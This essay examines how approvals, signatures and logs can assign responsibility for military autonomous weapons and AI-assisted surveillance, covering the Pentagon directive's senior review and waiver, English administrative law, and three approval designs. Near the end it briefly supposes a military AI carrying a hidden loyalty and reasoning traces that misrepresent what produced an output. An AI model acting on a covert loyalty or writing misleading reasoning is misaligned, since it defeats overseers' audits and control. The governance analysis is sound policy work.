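Many weapons don't need the senior review. The main exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Other exemptions cover some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at incoming objects, and non-lethal, non-kinetic systems used only against equipment. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms.

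CSIS argues that the definition should also cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, because people tend to apply it only to the drone or missile itself. This would fill a large gap as such software becomes more autonomous.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" if any one of the four senior officials who act as approvers requests it. So one approver's refusal may not be final, because another who wants the weapon can request a waiver. The waiver clause sets no time limit and does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public. Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the waiver among the "significant loopholes" that the 2023 version kept from the original.

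Outsiders know little about how the Pentagon has used the review. Breaking Defense quotes a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had needed to go through it. The article points out that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or the deputy secretary had granted waivers. Later statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that October that, after months of questions from a reporter, it was still unclear whether any reviews had taken place. Britain publishes how many warrants its judges refuse, but there is no such public figure for autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the senior review has prevented anything.

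### Does the directive still stand?

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said the update was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that a rushed revision could shorten testing and weaken safeguards. The deadline fell in early September, but it's unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, and so whether the 2023 approval rules still apply in December 2026.

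Forethought had noted that the government could withdraw the directive at any time, but Congress could make that harder. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The House version would mainly require the Pentagon to update the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the new rules' path through Congress as uncertain.

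Laws are slow to change, which is an advantage if a president wants to remove a safeguard but a disadvantage if the technology changes. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be outdated six months after Congress wrote it. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, was not especially worried about the new revision because he expected the military to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect continued testing, but a weaker reason to expect protection against a leader who misuses reliable weapons.

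### What a signature commits an official to

An official can sign an AI system's recommendation without knowing how often the system is wrong. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that English law already requires public authorities to find out.

The duty comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, but the education secretary ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He had not done enough, because he had not found out whether the council could manage without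 the teachers.

The duty is fairly limited. Authorities mostly decide for themselves how much to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not just because another inquiry would have been sensible. But courts also hold that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is that the official has the relevant facts.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, officials should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much they must inquire depends on how heavily they rely on the system. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the existing test is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because it may be irrational for an authority to rely substantially on a system's recommendation without knowing whether the system is reliable. Courts may not accept Huq's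 proposal for how they should apply the duty to inquire. But the Investigatory Powers Tribunal took a similar view of human advice when it ruled that ministers should have asked how serious MI5's data problem was.

The duty matters more because adding a human reviewer can remove other protections. Since 5 February 2026, people in Britain have had specific rights when a significant decision about them is based solely on automated processing of personal data. They can get information about the decision, make their case, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. These rights don't apply where a human is meaningfully involved. An agency that requires an official to review each recommendation may therefore take them away, and the person affected could end up worse off if the official checks too little.

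In English law the duty to make inquiries falls on the public authority, and a court that finds a breach can rule the decision unlawful without deciding which official should have asked. If three officials signed, each might have assumed that another had checked the system's error rate. For signatures to help show who was responsible, the form would have to record what each official checked. An official who signs the statement "I have read the latest test results, and 4% of this system's matches were false" commits to much more than one who signs "I approve".

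### More hands with narrower duties

Thompson admits that his solution to the problem of many hands is ironic, because it calls for more hands, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". He bases the details partly on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The agency that regulated offshore drilling was also supposed to encourage it, and safety suffered. The government later split the agency into three.

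Thompson also wanted another body, such as a citizens' advisory council that includes local residents, to look at drilling from the public's side, because expert regulators often share the industry's outlook. He calls this horizontal oversight, since neither body is above the other. He is warier of vertical oversight, in which each level checks the one below, because it tends to repeat the same work at every level and somebody then has to oversee the overseers. The senior review of autonomous weapons is horizontal, but its three approvers all have the same job, so it has much of the duplication that Thompson wanted to avoid.

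An overseer needs both independence and knowledge. Thompson derives these two requirements from his test for individual blame, which excuses people who acted under compulsion or in ignorance. The requirements can conflict because the people who know an organisation best often have friends there. An official from an AI surveillance unit would understand its system but might be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues. A judge would be more independent but might not understand the system.

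Thompson's best example of vertical oversight concerns the agencies that rated the safety of investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks selling the investments chose and paid the agencies, so the agencies had a reason to give high ratings. The Senate backed a plan, later dropped, for an independent board to assign an agency to each new investment of this kind. The board would not have checked the ratings, so it would not have duplicated the agencies' work. A similar board could assign approvers to AI surveillance requests so that no unit could take its weakest cases to the most agreeable official.

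### One surveillance request, three ways to approve it

Imagine an intelligence agency with an AI system that estimates how likely people are to be working for a foreign government. A minister's aide asks an analyst to run it on the organisers of an opposition campaign. One organiser, who calls relatives abroad every week, gets a high score, and the agency seeks permission to read her messages. The file is accurate, but it doesn't include the aide's involvement or the reason the analyst searched for the organiser.

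The agency could require approval in three ways:

- **Identical signatures:** three officials each sign a statement that the surveillance is necessary, lawful and proportionate.
- **Separate certificates:** one official certifies that the system works, another that the evidence about the organiser is accurate, and a lawyer that the law allows the surveillance.
- **An owner and two blockers:** one senior official makes the request and answers for all of it, while two others can each block it by giving written reasons.

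Under each arrangement, any of the three officials can stop the surveillance, so Naumov and Tao's definition would make all three responsible for a wrongful approval. The arrangements differ in what each official must look at and what an investigator could later use against them.

When three people sign the same statement, each has a chance to ask why the analyst searched for this woman. But they all read the same file, and each may expect the others to ask. If none does, all three have failed in the same way, and their statements don't help an investigator decide who failed most.

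Separate certificates make it easier to trace a false statement to one person, but in this case every certificate is true. The system works as designed, the organiser does call abroad, and the score may meet the legal standard. Unless someone has to certify how the search began, none of the three jobs includes checking for a political motive. A fourth certificate would fix this, but only if somebody had anticipated the problem.

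An owner can't point to such a gap, because the owner's job covers the whole request. Thompson distinguishes being responsible for an outcome, which means contributing to it, from being accountable, which means having to answer for it. The owner is accountable from the start, and an inquiry can then decide how much blame the owner, the aide and the analyst each deserve.

| What the approvers knew | Identical signatures | Separate certificates | An owner and two blockers |
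|---|---|---|---|
| None knew about the aide | All three answer equally for not asking | Perhaps no approver answers | The owner answers for not asking; a blocker does too if the file should have raised doubts |
| One knew | That person is to blame, but the identical statements don't show who it was | That person is to blame, even if their own certificate was true | An owner who knew is to blame for making the request, and a blocker who knew for not stopping it |
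| All three knew | All three are to blame | All three are to blame | All three are to blame, the owner most of all |

The aide and the analyst are to blame in every case, if investigators can find out what they did. In the last row, no arrangement would have prevented the abuse, because everyone who could have refused was willing to take part.

An owner with two blockers seems the best choice, and it resembles Hamilton's preference for a single nominator whose choices others could reject. Each blocker should, as with the separate certificates, have something definite to check, such as the system's logs or the original evidence, so that the two don't just repeat the owner's reading of the file. The owner should also have to state who asked for the search and why. No experiment has compared these three arrangements, so the case for the owner rests on the earlier evidence about shared files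 and duplicated work. That case also concerns attribution more than prevention.

Someone must also keep the form up to date. Thompson wants governments to name an overseer in advance. If a new kind of abuse appears that no question covers, this overseer would have to add a question and would be accountable for failing to do so.

### Scapegoats and defensive refusals

Naming an owner can make it easy to blame the wrong person. A minister could make a junior officer the owner of every request and then dismiss that officer after a scandal, while the aide who chose the target keeps their job. A Pentagon official, asked about autonomous weapons, told NOTUS that responsibility "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This statement rightly excludes the software, but it covers everyone from a young operator to the President, and the operator is usually the easiest to punish.

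Thompson's requirements for overseers are also a reasonable test of whether an owner is a scapegoat. The owner should be able to refuse without losing their job and to see the logs and test results. An official who can do neither has an excuse under Thompson's criteria, and whoever designed the post should take the blame instead.

An owner with real power may become too cautious. Suppose the owner expects ten times as much blame for approving an improper request as for refusing a sound one. If p is the chance that a request is improper, the owner minimises expected blame by refusing when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above about 9%. The owner would therefore refuse a request that was 90% likely to be sound. If both mistakes attracted equal blame, the owner would refuse only when the request was more likely than not to be improper.

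British judges show no sign of refusing too often, since they rarely refuse a warrant at all. But they aren't responsible for the requests, and most are late in their careers and have little to fear from a scandal. An agency could discourage needless refusals by reviewing a sample of refusals as well as approvals. Requiring officials to give written reasons when they refuse also helps, because others can then scrutinise those reasons. Forethought accepts that some of its rules might slow the government's use of AI. It favours safeguards that take away little capability, because it thinks protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition.

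### Approvers who answer to one leader

Every approver in the Pentagon's senior review works for the President, as does the deputy secretary who can waive it. These officials may well stop an armed service from deploying an unreliable drone too soon, because they have different jobs and no reason to want the drone to fail, but they are much less likely to stop a President who chose them partly for their loyalty. New York's Council of Appointment had the same weakness once a single party picked all its members.

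To protect against a coup, multi-party authorisation needs at least one approver whom the leader can't easily appoint or dismiss. That could be a judge, as with British warrants, or an official who answers to Congress. Forethought's idea of sending reports to courts and congressional committees follows the same reasoning, but it gives them information rather than a veto. A veto would be hard to use in combat, where people could die while soldiers wait for a judge. It seems more practical when military AI is used inside the country, where a coup would take place.

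Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power. But it argues that no single person can remove certain safeguards, such as oversight by other branches of government, and that leaders may not consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. It also recommends buying military AI from several companies. Like independent approval, this could help because a hidden loyalty built into one company's system would not automatically control the others.

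### Logs that nobody outside can read

A log helps establish who was responsible only if investigators can read it. Making AI logs federal records would require agencies to preserve them, but the most important ones would probably be classified, so they could stay unpublished, like the Pentagon's report on Minab.

Automatic reports to a court or committee would be more useful because they wouldn't depend on the agency's willingness to disclose. But it is hard to define what counts as suspicious, and if the agency writes the definition, a search for opposition organisers may never trigger a report. Forethought is hopeful about auditing because AI systems write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can scan. That works only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the output, and an auditing system similar to the one it checks might overlook the same things.

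Federal Reserve officials disagreed less on the record once they expected people to read it, so publishing everything could discourage dissent even where secrecy isn't needed. An agency could instead record each approver's decision and reasons, let an outside body read them immediately, and publish the refusals later.

In the campaign organiser's case, even a complete log of the AI system would show that the analyst searched for her name, but not that the aide had telephoned to suggest it. If the owner has to state in writing who asked for the search, the owner must either record the aide's call or knowingly sign a false statement, unless the analyst has lied to the owner about it.
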